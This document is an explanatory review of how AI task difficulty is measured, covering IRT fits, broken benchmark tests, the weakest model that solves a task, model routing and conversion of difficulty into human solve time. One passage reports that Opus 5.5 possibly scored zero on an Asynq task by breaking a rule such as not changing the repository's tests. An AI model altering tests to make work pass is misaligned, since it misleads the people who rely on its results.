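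Average pass rates mislead when different models attempt different tasks. Suppose M1 and M2 attempt tasks A and B, while M4 and M5 attempt A and C. The average pass rate is about 39% on B and 62% on C, even though C is harder. IRT recovers the correct order because all four models attempted A. M1's log-odds of success are 1 on A and −1 on B, so B is two units harder than A. M4's are 4 on A and 0 on C, so C is four units harder than A and two units harder than B. Without A, the two pairs of models would have no task in common, and the comparison between B and C would depend on the prior alone.

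*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) studies the same problem when the goal is to rank systems rather than tasks. Averages ranked systems well when the table was full, and fairly well when half the cells were missing at random. They failed badly only when the table was sparse, the items differed a lot in difficulty, and that difficulty affected which cells were missing. IRT's ranking kept a correlation above 0.95 even with 30% of the cells filled and the gaps strongly biased, provided each system had attempted at least two items and each item had results from at least three systems.

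Leaderboards for AI agents often lack this overlap, since two benchmarks rarely test the same combination of model and scaffold. But individual models and scaffolds do recur across benchmarks, so Ge and colleagues can link benchmarks that share few agents by splitting each agent's ability into one part for the model and one for the scaffold.

### Unsolved tasks and broken tests

The results set no upper limit on the difficulty of a task that every model fails. For M5, which has an ability of 2, the formula's probability of failure is 95% at a difficulty of 5 and 99.97% at a difficulty of 10. A higher difficulty always fits the failures better, so only the prior keeps the estimate finite.

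In Turkel and colleagues' study, all 13 models failed all 16 attempts at six of the 84 tasks, so the estimated difficulty of those six depended heavily on the prior. With the original prior it was about 2.3, which a model somewhat better than the ones tested might reach. With a much looser prior it rose to about 11.8, on a scale where a typical difference between models is about 1. The order of the tasks hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.999), so the ranking is trustworthy even though the distances between tasks aren't. The estimate for a task that every model always solves also depends heavily on the prior, but a looser prior lowers it.

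Liu and colleagues exclude the tasks in the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench that none of their models solved. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it leaves the hardest tasks without a rating. In *CWE-bench*, 66 of the 250 tasks have a difficulty above the strongest agent's ability, and this number ranges from 48 to 78 when the data are resampled. If no agent solved a task, we can conclude only that its difficulty lies above the range of the agents tested.

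A task can also be unsolved because its test is broken. Krsteski and Meyer note that a task's fitted difficulty may reflect that the task is infeasible, that its test is too strict or that models have already seen it in training. They cite an OpenAI audit that found serious problems with the test or the description in 59.4% of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. One of these tasks, whose description left out necessary information, had a success rate of 9% and a fitted difficulty of 2.58, higher than 90% of the tasks in that benchmark. The statistical model cannot distinguish this task from one that is really that hard.

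Krsteski and Meyer suggest catching such tasks by comparing a task's fitted difficulty with the difficulty predicted from its text. The faulty task was much harder than predicted, and another, which the audit discusses as an example of contamination, was easier. But both tasks had the same predicted difficulty (0.05, about average for the benchmark), so these two cases show only that one task was harder than average and the other easier. Turkel and colleagues checked their six unsolved tasks more directly. They confirmed that a human-written solution passes each task's test, and compared each test with the task's instructions. This rules out an impossible test, but a test that accepts the human-written solution can still reject other correct ones.

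### Whose difficulty is it?

If the one-parameter model were exactly right, estimating difficulties from a different set of models would shift them all by the same amount. Some evidence suggests that real difficulties are stable in this way. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fitted IRT separately to two halves of its pool of models and found strong agreement. Difficulty was also more stable than discrimination across translations of the same benchmark. But two halves of one pool contain similar kinds of models, so their agreement doesn't show that the difficulties would hold for next year's models or for models from a developer outside the pool.

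The 13 models in *OpenGameEval* come from four families: five GPT models, three Claude, three Gemini and two GLM. Differences between families account for about 79% of the variance in the models' abilities, compared with 25% when Turkel and colleagues shuffled the family labels. The pool is therefore closer to four independent test-takers than to 13, and the GPT models' results influence the difficulty estimates more than the GLM models' results do.

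Models from different developers can also share weaknesses. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of unknown quantities and compared their average errors on each question. Across pairs of models, these errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods that limit the influence of extreme cases. Pairs from the same family weren't noticeably more correlated than other pairs. At a correlation of 0.65, averaging 15 models reduces error no more than averaging 1.5 independent models would.

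Some of this correlation comes from difficulty, since models fail together on questions that are hard for all of them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) examined the results of 72 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and found that much of the apparent similarity between models disappeared once the analysis allowed some questions to be harder than others. The paper adds that the remaining similarity depends on which models are in the pool. This is a problem for estimating item difficulty, because a blind spot shared by every model in the pool is indistinguishable from difficulty, even though a model without that blind spot might do the task easily.

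Difficulty estimates also depend on the scaffold. Turkel and colleagues gave every model the same eight tools, the same system prompt and 300 seconds per attempt, so their estimates apply to models working under those conditions. Ge and colleagues found that adding a model's ability and a scaffold's ability predicts results almost as well as rating each combination separately. They caution that this may stop working as developers train models for particular scaffolds.

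### When one number can't order the tasks

Even with a fixed pool, which of two tasks is harder can depend on the model. Suppose Task E has a difficulty of 1.5 and a discrimination of 0.3. M3 succeeds at E in 39% of attempts and at C in 27%, while M5 succeeds at E in 54% and at C in 73%. The two tasks are equally hard for a model with an ability of about 0.8. Item difficulty ranks E as harder, which is correct only for models above that ability, so anyone choosing a weak model for a task would want the opposite ranking.

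The two-parameter model can represent this kind of crossing, but it still gives two models of equal ability the same chance of success on every task. Real models often don't fit that assumption. In *OpenGameEval*, five models have overall success rates within 1.1 percentage points of one another. Counting a task as solved when a model passes more than half its attempts, only 27 of the 84 tasks were solved by all five models, while 58 were solved by at least one. Turkel and colleagues simulated five identical models, which differ only by chance, and got typical values of 37 and 47. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash differ by 0.1 points overall, but their success rates differ significantly on 17 tasks, with one model better on eight and the other on nine. On a task that only requires turning on all the lights in a school, success rates across the 13 models range from 0% to 100%.

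Some of these differences depend on the kind of work. The same five models are within 5 points on tasks that require writing scripts, but differ by up to 12.5 points on tasks that change the scene directly. A multidimensional version of IRT gives each model several abilities. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) compared such a version with the two-parameter model, on mostly short tasks with clear right answers. The two predicted about equally well with 16 calibration items, but the multidimensional version was better for almost every model with 128, so the extra dimensions helped only when there were enough results to estimate them.

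### Predicting the difficulty of a new task

All of these methods need models to attempt the task first. Krsteski and Meyer (August 2026) test whether a task's description is enough to estimate its difficulty. Their dataset has 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, covering software, mathematics, web navigation, office work and other fields, and 497 agents built from 216 models and 90 scaffolds. By a rough calculation, only a tenth to a sixth of the possible agent–task pairs have a result. The data are a preliminary version of a larger collection that *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes as having 923,158 records from 30 benchmarks.

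The one-parameter fit to these results has an AUC of 0.937, but this is for the same results that produced the fit. AUC also gives credit for knowing which agents are strong. Krsteski and Meyer show this by keeping the fitted abilities and replacing the difficulties with worse ones:

| Difficulty given to each task | AUC | Task pairs within a benchmark in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| The fitted difficulty | 0.937 | 100% |
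| The average for its benchmark | 0.806 | 0% |
| The same value for every task | 0.715 | 0% |
| Another task's difficulty, at random | 0.610 | 50% |

The 0% values appear because ties count as wrong. Predictions can therefore reach an AUC of 0.8 without distinguishing between tasks in the same benchmark, so Krsteski and Meyer judge theirs by rank correlation within each benchmark.

For Krsteski and Meyer's predictor, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first writes a reasoning trace from the task's description. Small open models then read the trace and, at each point, assign probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or parts of words). The entropy of these probabilities measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next. The full predictor combines the entropy with the structure of the description, information about the benchmark and a numerical summary of the trace's meaning. Krsteski and Meyer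 estimate that this method takes 25 times fewer tokens than having agents attempt each task ten times.

The correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty was 0.399 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.225 for benchmarks left out of the training data. Description length alone gave correlations of 0.086 and 0.101, respectively. In a supplementary run with slightly higher correlations, the predictor ordered 68% of task pairs correctly for benchmarks in the training data and 60% for new ones, compared with 50% by chance. Its correlation also varied so much between new benchmarks that the predictions were probably useless for some of them.

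Ge and colleagues report better-looking results for coding tasks. On new SWE-bench Verified tasks, their best predictor had an AUC of 0.841, compared with 0.718 from using only each agent's average success rate. That baseline treats all tasks alike, so the improvement over it shows that the predictor can tell tasks apart. But the predictor had access to the task's tests and a reference solution, and someone with a new problem doesn't usually have the solution. An operator could expect something closer to 0.786, the AUC when a language model graded only the problem statement. On an unseen benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, the AUC was at most 0.696, far below the 0.913 from a fit that included the benchmark's results.

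### Rating a task on several scales

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rate a task on 18 demand scales instead of giving it a single difficulty number. A language model assigns the level on each scale by applying a written rubric to the task. It does not use any models' results on the task, so it can rate one that nobody has solved. Evaluators can then relate a model's failures to these levels and, as *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explains, predict its success on a single new task.

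But a profile of 18 levels doesn't put tasks in a single order, and level 3 on one scale may be much harder than level 3 on another. The original scales follow the rule of thumb that each step up makes success ten times rarer in the world's population. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tested this with human results from school assessments, reasoning tests and similar sources. They had language models estimate how the whole world's population would do on each item, given how a known group had done. For each scale, they kept only the items on which no other demand had a higher level, and measured the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level, which they call the base.

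| Scale | Estimated base | Fall in human success over two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 10 | 100-fold |
| Volume | 32 | about 1,000-fold |
| Attention | 17 | about 290-fold |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | about 45-fold |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 26-fold |
| Comprehension | 1 | none |

Raw levels are therefore not comparable across scales. The comprehension scale's base of about 1 also means that its higher levels didn't predict lower human success in these data. Romero and colleagues conclude that its upper levels are too easy and need harder items.

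The exact bases are much less certain than they appear in the table. Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so Romero and colleagues could check their method only by predicting a full sample's results from those of a subgroup. On ICAR, a set of reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 7 points when the subgroup's results were used unchanged. On TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points and correlated with the true results at about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroup's unadjusted results correlated at about 0.83, so by this measure the language models' adjustments made the estimates worse. The tests also contain few items at the highest levels, where the choice of base matters most.

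These errors matter less for predicting a particular model's success than for comparing the model with people. If evaluators have measured how often the model succeeds at each level of a scale, they can base predictions on those success rates, whatever share of people could do the same tasks.

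## The weakest model that succeeds

An evaluator can also rate a task without fitting a statistical model, by ranking a set of AI models from weakest to strongest and finding the lowest-ranked model that can do the task. To make the rating repeatable, the evaluator has to fix the models and their order, the pass rate that counts as success, the number of attempts, and the prompt, tools and time limit that every model gets.

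Unlike a fitted difficulty, the weakest model that succeeds is a system an operator can use. Finding it also requires little testing. If stronger models always do at least as well as weaker ones, the evaluator can start in the middle of the list and halve the remaining candidates after each test. Finding the weakest solver among 31 models then takes five tests, each consisting of one model's attempts at the task. A fitted difficulty needs results from several models on both this task and others.

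### Bars and attempts

The weakest solvers of the three invented tasks depend heavily on the standard:

| Standard | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% pass rate | M1 | M2 | M4 |
| 80% pass rate | M2 | M4 | none |
| At least one success in ten attempts, half the time | M1 | M1 | M2 |
| Ten successes in ten attempts, half the time | M3 | M5 | none |

M2 solves Task C in 12% of attempts, but its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is $1 - 0.88^{10}$, or about 72%. With 15 attempts, even M1 would be slightly more likely than not to succeed at least once. An operator benefits from the extra attempts only if someone or something can identify a successful one. Otherwise, the pass rate for a single attempt is what matters.

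The choice of standard matters for real models too. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) had seven leading models attempt 100 software tasks five times each. Practising engineers wrote the tasks as change requests for codebases they knew, and the graders award partial credit. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But Astra earned full credit on all five attempts at 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus 5.5. Which model counts as stronger therefore depends on whether one success is enough. No model met the stricter standard on 80 of the 100 tasks, so those tasks have no weakest solver and the rating can't rank them by difficulty.

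The evaluator also has to estimate pass rates from a limited number of attempts. Suppose each model attempts Task B ten times and needs five successes to pass. M1 has a 10% chance of passing by luck, and M2, whose true pass rate is exactly 50%, has a 38% chance of failing. The evaluator therefore gets the correct rating, M2, only about 56% of the time. Longer lists of models make lucky passes more likely to affect the rating, because it goes to the lowest-ranked model that passes. With ten models as weak as M1, at least one would pass about two-thirds of the time. With 64 attempts per model, M1 would almost never pass, but M2 would still fail about 45% of the time because its true pass rate is exactly at the 50% threshold.

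### Item difficulty, rounded up

When success follows the one-parameter curve from the previous section, the weakest solver at a 50% bar is the model with the lowest ability at or above the item's difficulty. Task C has a difficulty of 1, which equals M4's ability, so M4 is its weakest solver. M4 would also be the weakest solver of a task with a difficulty of 0.1, although it would succeed at that task 71% of the time rather than 50%. The wider the gaps in ability between models in the list, the more tasks get the same rating.

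Raising the required success rate increases the ability needed for every task by the same amount. At 80%, a model's ability has to exceed the task's difficulty by ln 4, or about 1.39. Tasks A, B and C then require abilities of −1.61, 0.39 and 2.39. The weakest listed model that meets the requirement is M2 for A and M4 for B, and no listed model meets it for C.

If tasks differ in discrimination, changing the bar can also change their order. Task E, from the previous section, has a difficulty of 1.5 and a discrimination of 0.3. At a 50% bar, its weakest solver is M5 and Task C's is M4, so E seems harder. At a 30% bar, E's weakest solver is M2, which succeeds 32% of the time, while C's is still M4, so C seems harder. Readers therefore need to know the bar even to tell which of two tasks a rating system treats as more demanding.

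### Do stronger models solve everything that weaker ones solve?

An operator who reads that M2 is the weakest model to solve a task will assume that M3, M4 and M5 can solve it too. This is true if the results form a Guttman scale, in which anyone who succeeds at a hard item also succeeds at all the easier ones. *MOOCs Meet Measurement Theory* (2015) gives the example of arithmetic skills ordered from counting to division, where a person who can divide can also do everything earlier in the list.

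At a 50% bar, the five invented models fit this pattern. M1 passes only Task A, M2 and M3 pass A and B, and M4 and M5 pass all three. Single attempts don't always fit it, since M4 will solve C and fail B about 6% of the time. Testing the assumption on real models therefore requires repeated attempts, because bad luck on a single attempt can look like a break in the order.

In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 20 responses per model to every question in six benchmarks. They used three lists of six models. Two lists each covered one generation of the Qwen family, and the third mixed Llama, GLM and DeepSeek models. They ranked the models within each list separately for each benchmark. For every question, they then found the pass rates closest to the observed ones that never fall as the models get stronger. They flagged the question if chance would produce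 a gap as large as the one between the observed and fitted rates less than 5% of the time.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 models | Qwen2.5 models | Mixed families |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 8.2% | 4.3% | 7.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 8.9% | 3.8% | 28.1% |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 20.0% | 20.3% | 27.5% |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 25.3% | 25.8% | 37.0% |
| MMLU (multiple choice, many subjects) | 31.8% | 26.8% | 31.0% |
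| GPQA (multiple choice, graduate science) | 56.3% | 48.2% | 57.6% |

If the assumption held for every question, chance alone would flag up to about 5% of them, so the mathematics questions fit it well within one model family. The multiple-choice questions fit it badly, and guessing may be part of the reason. A weak model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, so it outscores a stronger model that always picks a plausible wrong option. On questions of factual recall, a smaller model may have learned a fact that a larger one did not.

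Some of the flagged questions are faulty. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, explain that if one ability drives performance on a test, results on any two items should rise together. An item that breaks this pattern may have a wrong answer key or more than one defensible answer. Hu and colleagues inspected flagged questions and found such faults, including duplicate answer options and incorrect reference answers. But they describe only one case per benchmark, so it isn't clear how much of GPQA's 56% comes from bad questions.

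*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were more accurate on average than models with 70 billion or more. The average gap on these problems was 28 percentage points.

Hakim attributes the large models' mistakes to overlong answers, in which extra reasoning introduces errors. A new prompt that required short answers to these problems raised the large models' accuracy by 26 points and lowered the small models' by 3. On the school mathematics problems, the large models went from 13 points behind the small ones to almost 8 points ahead. This shows that the weakest model to solve a problem can depend on the wording of the prompt, but it probably overstates the effect of brevity.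 Hakim selected these problems because the large models did badly on them, so almost any change of prompt would have restored some of their accuracy. The follow-up also counted a model with only 32 billion parameters as "large".

Reversals become rarer as the size gap between the models grows. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compared models from the same family that process images and text. When one model had at least twice the parameters of the other, the smaller model was clearly ahead in 3.3% of 9,768 comparisons. When the smallest model in a family was compared with the largest, the smallest was clearly ahead in 9 of 666 comparisons (1.4%). These comparisons use average scores on groups of questions, so they miss reversals on single questions that cancel out in the average.

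*ExpertCrowd-SWE* shows the same pattern for individual tasks. Opus 5.5 scores 21 points higher on average than Claude Fable 5.1 but does worse on 13 of 100 tasks. Fable scores 6.5 points higher on average than Gemini 3.8 Flash but does worse on 33 of 99. An operator can therefore choose a more expensive model that scores well above the weakest solver on average, to reduce the risk that it does worse than that solver on a particular task.

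The overall ranking of the two leading models is a very poor guide to which will do better on a given task. Opus 5.5 averages 67.3% and Astra 63.7%, which is not a statistically significant difference, but their task scores correlate at only 0.42. They differ by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Opus 5.5 ahead on eight and Astra on six. Run-to-run noise explains little of this, since a rough calculation from the reported spreads suggests that removing it would raise the correlation only to about 0.45. The selection of tasks probably matters more, because Vrdoljak and colleagues kept tasks that are hard for frontier models and so left out many on which both would have scored well. The models also used different tools, since each ran in the interface its developer designed for it.

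The most extreme reversal is on a task about cancelling jobs in Asynq, a system for queuing background work. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which ranks sixth of seven overall, averages 75.6%, while Opus 5.5 scores zero on every attempt. Opus may have failed because it broke a rule rather than because it lacked skill. The benchmark gives zero to any solution that breaks certain rules, such as a ban on changing the repository's own tests, and Vrdoljak and colleagues use this task to illustrate those rules. An operator would still have to reject the solution, but a different instruction might fix the problem where a stronger model wouldn't.

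### Ranking the models

Parameter count is a tempting way to rank models because it requires no testing, and within one family it can work well. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all trained to imitate the same larger model, DeepSeek-R1. One of their four tasks was to add up a list of $n$ whole numbers between 0 and 100. They fitted the chance of a correct answer with the curve

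$$p(n) = p_\infty + (p_0 - p_\infty)\,e^{-n/\nu}$$

where $p_0$ is the success rate that the curve implies for an empty list, $p_\infty$ is the rate it approaches for very long lists, and $\nu$ sets how slowly success falls as the list grows. The estimate of $\nu$ rose from 26 for the smallest model to 364 for the largest. If success started at 100% and fell towards zero, these values would put the 50% point at about 18 numbers for the smallest model and 252 for the largest.

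On this task, $\nu$ grew roughly as the parameter count to the power 0.69 (95% credible interval 0.53 to 0.85). Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the length of list a model can handle by about 1.6, and handling a list twice as long takes about 2.7 times the parameters. An evaluator could use this relationship to estimate the smallest model in this family that can add up a list of a given length, even for lengths nobody has tested.

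The relationship holds for one family on four simple tasks, and Laber and colleagues say they don't know how far it generalises. Across families, size can be a poor guide to capability. Zhao, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Reasoning Efficiency through Prompt Difficulty Prediction*, tested eight models on 3,136 mathematics and science problems. s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, did best, ahead of models with 49 and 70 billion. Mixtral-8x7B, an older model, came last, behind newer ones with seven or eight billion.

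Even the size of a single model can be ambiguous. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. One Qwen model in *On the Limits of Scale* has 30 billion parameters but uses 3 billion at a time, and on several groups of visual questions it does worse than a 32-billion-parameter model that uses all of them. These two models would be next to each other in a list ordered by total parameters but far apart in one ordered by active parameters.

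Parameter count also doesn't reflect how much a model reasons before it answers. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines a problem's difficulty for one model as the shortest stretch of reasoning after which the model answers correctly. By this definition, a model may fail a problem only because its reasoning budget is too small. The same model run with two reasoning budgets should therefore count as two entries in the list, just as a model with two sets of tools should.

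Ranking models by their results on tasks similar to the one being rated is safer, but the ranking won't hold for every other kind of task. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came third among the same seven models on another software benchmark, DeepSWE, within a point of the leader. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* it is almost 35 points behind the leader, in a group of three models whose order could easily be due to chance. If the weakest model that solves a task comes from such a group, we can't tell from the rating which of the three is really the weakest that can solve it.

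Measured difficulty depends on which models are used as well as how they are ordered. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, split eight models into two groups of four and ranked the same problems once for each group, by how many of its models failed them. The two rankings correlated at 0.85 on one set of competition mathematics problems but only 0.52 on another.

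### Routing

Companies that run several models use a version of this rating to save money. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes two approaches. In routing, a program picks a model before any model has answered. In cascading, a weaker model answers first, and the system passes the problem to a stronger one if the answer doesn't seem good enough. A cascade therefore tries successively stronger models to find the weakest one that succeeds, but it needs some kind of verifier to determine when to stop.

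A router has to predict which model is the weakest that can solve a problem before any model has attempted it. Zhao and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict whether each model in a pool will answer a problem correctly, based on the internal activity of s1.1-32B as it reads the problem. Their router then sends the problem to the weakest model whose predicted chance of success exceeds a threshold. With a well-chosen threshold, the system matched the accuracy of using s1.1-32B for every problem while using about two-thirds as much compute. Before building the router, they removed three models from the pool because their accuracy was out of line with their running time. In a pool where accuracy and running time don't rise together, the weakest model that succeeds may not be the one that uses the least compute.

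Moslem and Kelleher write that a good routing system can outperform even its strongest model. Routing can improve accuracy on average only if a weaker model has a higher pass rate than the strongest one on some problems. Otherwise, sending a problem to a weaker model could only save money. Zhao and colleagues found that every model in their set solved some problems that each of the others failed, and that Mixtral solved a few that s1.1-32B didn't. But a few such cases are weak evidence, because they can arise by chance. If M1 and M5 each attempted 3,136 problems like Task C once, M1 would succeed where M5 failed on about 40 of them, even though M5 is far better at every one. The router's advantage over s1.1-32B may also be due to chance, since it was slight and the test set had only 628 problems.

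Sending the hardest problems to the strongest model isn't always the best use of money, because that model may fail them too. In the invented example, moving from M2 to M4 raises the pass rate by 10 points on Task A and by 38 points on each of Tasks B and C. The largest gain, 46 points, comes on a task of difficulty 0, halfway between the two models' abilities. On a task of difficulty 3, the gain is only 10 points.

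Bao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared GPT-5.4 with the average of two weaker models, Gemma and Phi, on mathematics problems and exam questions:

| Difficulty | Problems | Weaker models | GPT-5.4 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 33 | 0% | 33% | +33 |
| Hard | 35 | 23% | 69% | +46 |
| Easy | 37 | 61% | 92% | +31 |
| Easiest | 95 | 100% | 94% | −6 |

The weaker models' scores of exactly 0% and 100% suggest that their own results helped decide which problems counted as hardest and easiest. If so, GPT-5.4's small loss on the easiest problems may only reflect that they were chosen using the weaker models' successes and not its own, so the loss doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is worse at easy work. The larger gain in the middle makes sense either way, but with about 35 problems in each of the top three bands, the exact differences between those bands are uncertain.

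These middling problems are hard to recognise in advance. Bao and colleagues reworded each problem in seven ways, measured how often a weak model gave the same answer, and sent the problem to a stronger model only when the agreement was neither very high nor very low. Across four settings with 280 test problems each, this beat the best alternative by 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 4.4 percentage points. In three of the four, the best alternative was to choose problems at random, and a gain of 0.3 points is about one problem. Agreement between answers is only a rough guide to difficulty (the correlation was about 0.55 on the mathematics problems), so the rule sends the stronger model some problems it cannot solve and withholds others that it would have solved.

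## How far the three ratings agree

Item difficulty and the weakest model that succeeds are almost bound to agree, because both are based on models' successes and failures at the same tasks. They diverge mainly when tasks differ in discrimination (how sharply they separate stronger models from weaker ones) or when a weaker model solves a task that a stronger one fails. Solve time is measured on people, so researchers have to check with data whether it agrees with the other two ratings.

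Spearman's rank correlation is a common measure of agreement. It is 1 when two ratings put the tasks in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. For the three invented tasks, item difficulty and the weakest solver at a 50% bar have a correlation of 1. Each correlates at only 0.5 with human solve time, because Task B takes people much longer than Task C but is easier for every model.

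### From difficulty to hours

Liu and colleagues tested whether difficulty for models can replace timing people, which is slow and expensive. Their method, BRIDGE, fits the two-parameter model to results from METR's original 170 tasks and four other benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) and GDPval (professional work from 44 occupations). It then fits a straight line to METR's tasks:

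$$\ln t = c + m\,b$$

Here $t$ is the human solve time, $b$ is the item difficulty, and $c$ and $m$ are constants. At the fitted slope, each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the human solve time by about 2.26, so a task two units harder takes about five times as long. Anyone can then estimate the human solve time of a new task from its difficulty.

The line accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time (an R² of 0.81). This is a close fit, but the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. If they were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, predictions of human time would typically be off by a factor of about three. Difficulty would then distinguish a five-minute task from a five-hour one, but often not from a 15-minute one. Some of the prediction error comes from errors in the human times themselves.

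The conversion also works only from difficulty to solve time. Predicting difficulty from solve time requires a different line, because a prediction from imperfect evidence should stay closer to the average. With an R² of 0.81, the expected difficulty rises by one unit for every 2.7-fold increase in time, rather than every 2.26-fold.

Liu and colleagues checked their predictions on Cybench, whose tasks come from capture-the-flag contests with recorded first-solve times. The predicted time was between half and double the recorded time for 92.3% of the tasks, but the R² was only 0.45. R² can be low even when most errors are small, because it compares the errors with how much the tasks differ from one another. If both figures refer to logarithms of time and the errors are roughly log-normal, the recorded times typically differ from their average by a factor of only about 1.7. Under these assumptions,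 predicting the same time for every task would put about 81% of them within the band, so 92.3% is a modest improvement.

A few very large errors could also produce both figures. Since 92.3% is 12 out of 13, the sample may have been as small as 13 tasks, and one very large error could then lower the R² a lot. The check also leaves out the tasks that no model solved, which are probably among the longest.

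The match in absolute times is also a little suspicious. BRIDGE learns from typical solvers' times, while Cybench's times come from contest winners, so accurate predictions should be longer than the recorded times. When Liu and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate an expert's time from the task description, their estimates did consistently exceed the recorded times. Some of their apparent error may be the difference between a typical expert and a contest winner.

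On SWE-bench Verified, the median predicted time rises with each of the annotators' four time bands, and BRIDGE matches the bands better than its competitors do. The two language models' estimates fell in too narrow a range to separate the longer issues. This fits *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), which asked more than 20 models to judge how hard questions are for students. The models' judgments converged with one another rather than with the students' actual difficulties, and larger models weren't reliably better.

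The other method converted plain success rates to log-odds, and it gave times that were too short on both benchmarks. Plain success rates aren't comparable between the benchmarks because different models attempted each one. The models that attempted METR's tasks go back to GPT-2, while those that attempted Cybench include GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

IRT can correct for this only if some models attempted both sets of tasks, and BRIDGE has few such models. GPT-4o is the only model with results on both METR's tasks and Cybench. No model with results on METR's tasks also has results on MLE-bench or GDPval, so the predicted times for those two benchmarks depend on an indirect link, mostly through six models that attempted both METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified.

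Liu and colleagues had results for 51% of the possible model–task pairs. To test whether the gaps matter, they removed between 10% and 70% of these results at random and re-estimated the task difficulties. The new difficulties had a rank correlation with the original ones of 0.97 when half the results were removed, and 0.94 when 70% were removed, which left 15% of the table. This suggests that random gaps matter little, but the real gaps are whole benchmarks that a model never attempted. Removing the six linking models would be a much harder test.

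### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

A relationship can have a high R² without being linear. METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time lowers a model's log-odds of success by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026, using METR's newer suite of 228 tasks and results from 26 AI models. They replaced it with a flexible curve that can rise steeply in some places and hardly at all in others, but can't fall.

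Their fuller version is a one-parameter model in which the difficulty has three parts:

$$b = f(\log_2 t) + u + e$$

The curve $f$ gives the average difficulty of tasks that take people time $t$. The term $u$ is shared by all tasks in the same family, such as variants of one programming exercise, and $e$ is specific to each task. Two tasks of equal length can therefore differ in difficulty, and the fit estimates how large these differences are at each length. All 26 models share the same curve.

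Nguyen and Fithian tested the curve on results left out of the fit. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from curves fitted to the other four. They used four scores. Two measure how good the predicted probabilities are. The other two use only the 50% and 80% time horizons, and penalise failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones. For the 80% horizon, the score penalises such a failure four times as heavily as such a success.

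They calculated each score using three weightings of large and small families, making 12 comparisons. The flexible curve beat the straight line on all 12, both in the fuller version and a simpler one without the terms $u$ and $e$. Most of the gain came from models from about the time of GPT-4, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual models, the difference was too small to rule out chance, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling them.

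The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a 25-minute task is, on average, hardly more difficult for models than a three-minute one. Nguyen and Fithian use "predictiveness" to mean how well human time predicts difficulty, and hence success. Predictiveness is strong across METR's whole suite but weak within the flat stretch, as it is on the workplace tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied.

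In METR's data, equal ratios of human time don't correspond to equal differences in difficulty. A model needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a 4-minute horizon, whatever the length of the task.

Nguyen and Fithian don't settle why the stretch is flat. One possible cause is the overhead that METR saw in its recordings of short tasks. If that overhead varies from task to task, some of the differences in recorded time have little to do with the work itself.

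### Does BRIDGE's straight line survive?

BRIDGE's line can roughly convert difficulty to solve time across tasks of very different lengths, but it can't reliably tell short tasks apart. On the line, difficulty rises by 3.3 units between 2 and 30 minutes, whereas Nguyen and Fithian find almost no change in difficulty on average over that range. A task with a difficulty near that flat level could therefore take anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes, but BRIDGE predicts a single time. This affects a large share of its predictions, because those for both SWE-bench Verified and GDPval cluster around 4 to 15 minutes.

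Liu and colleagues also have a theoretical reason to expect a straight line. They argue that models' abilities rise steadily over time on the IRT scale, while METR's horizons grow exponentially. Ability should then rise in proportion to the logarithm of the horizon, and so should difficulty, which is on the same scale. But METR calculates its horizons from a curve that already assumes this relationship between success and the logarithm of human time, so the argument can't show that the relationship is straight for individual tasks.

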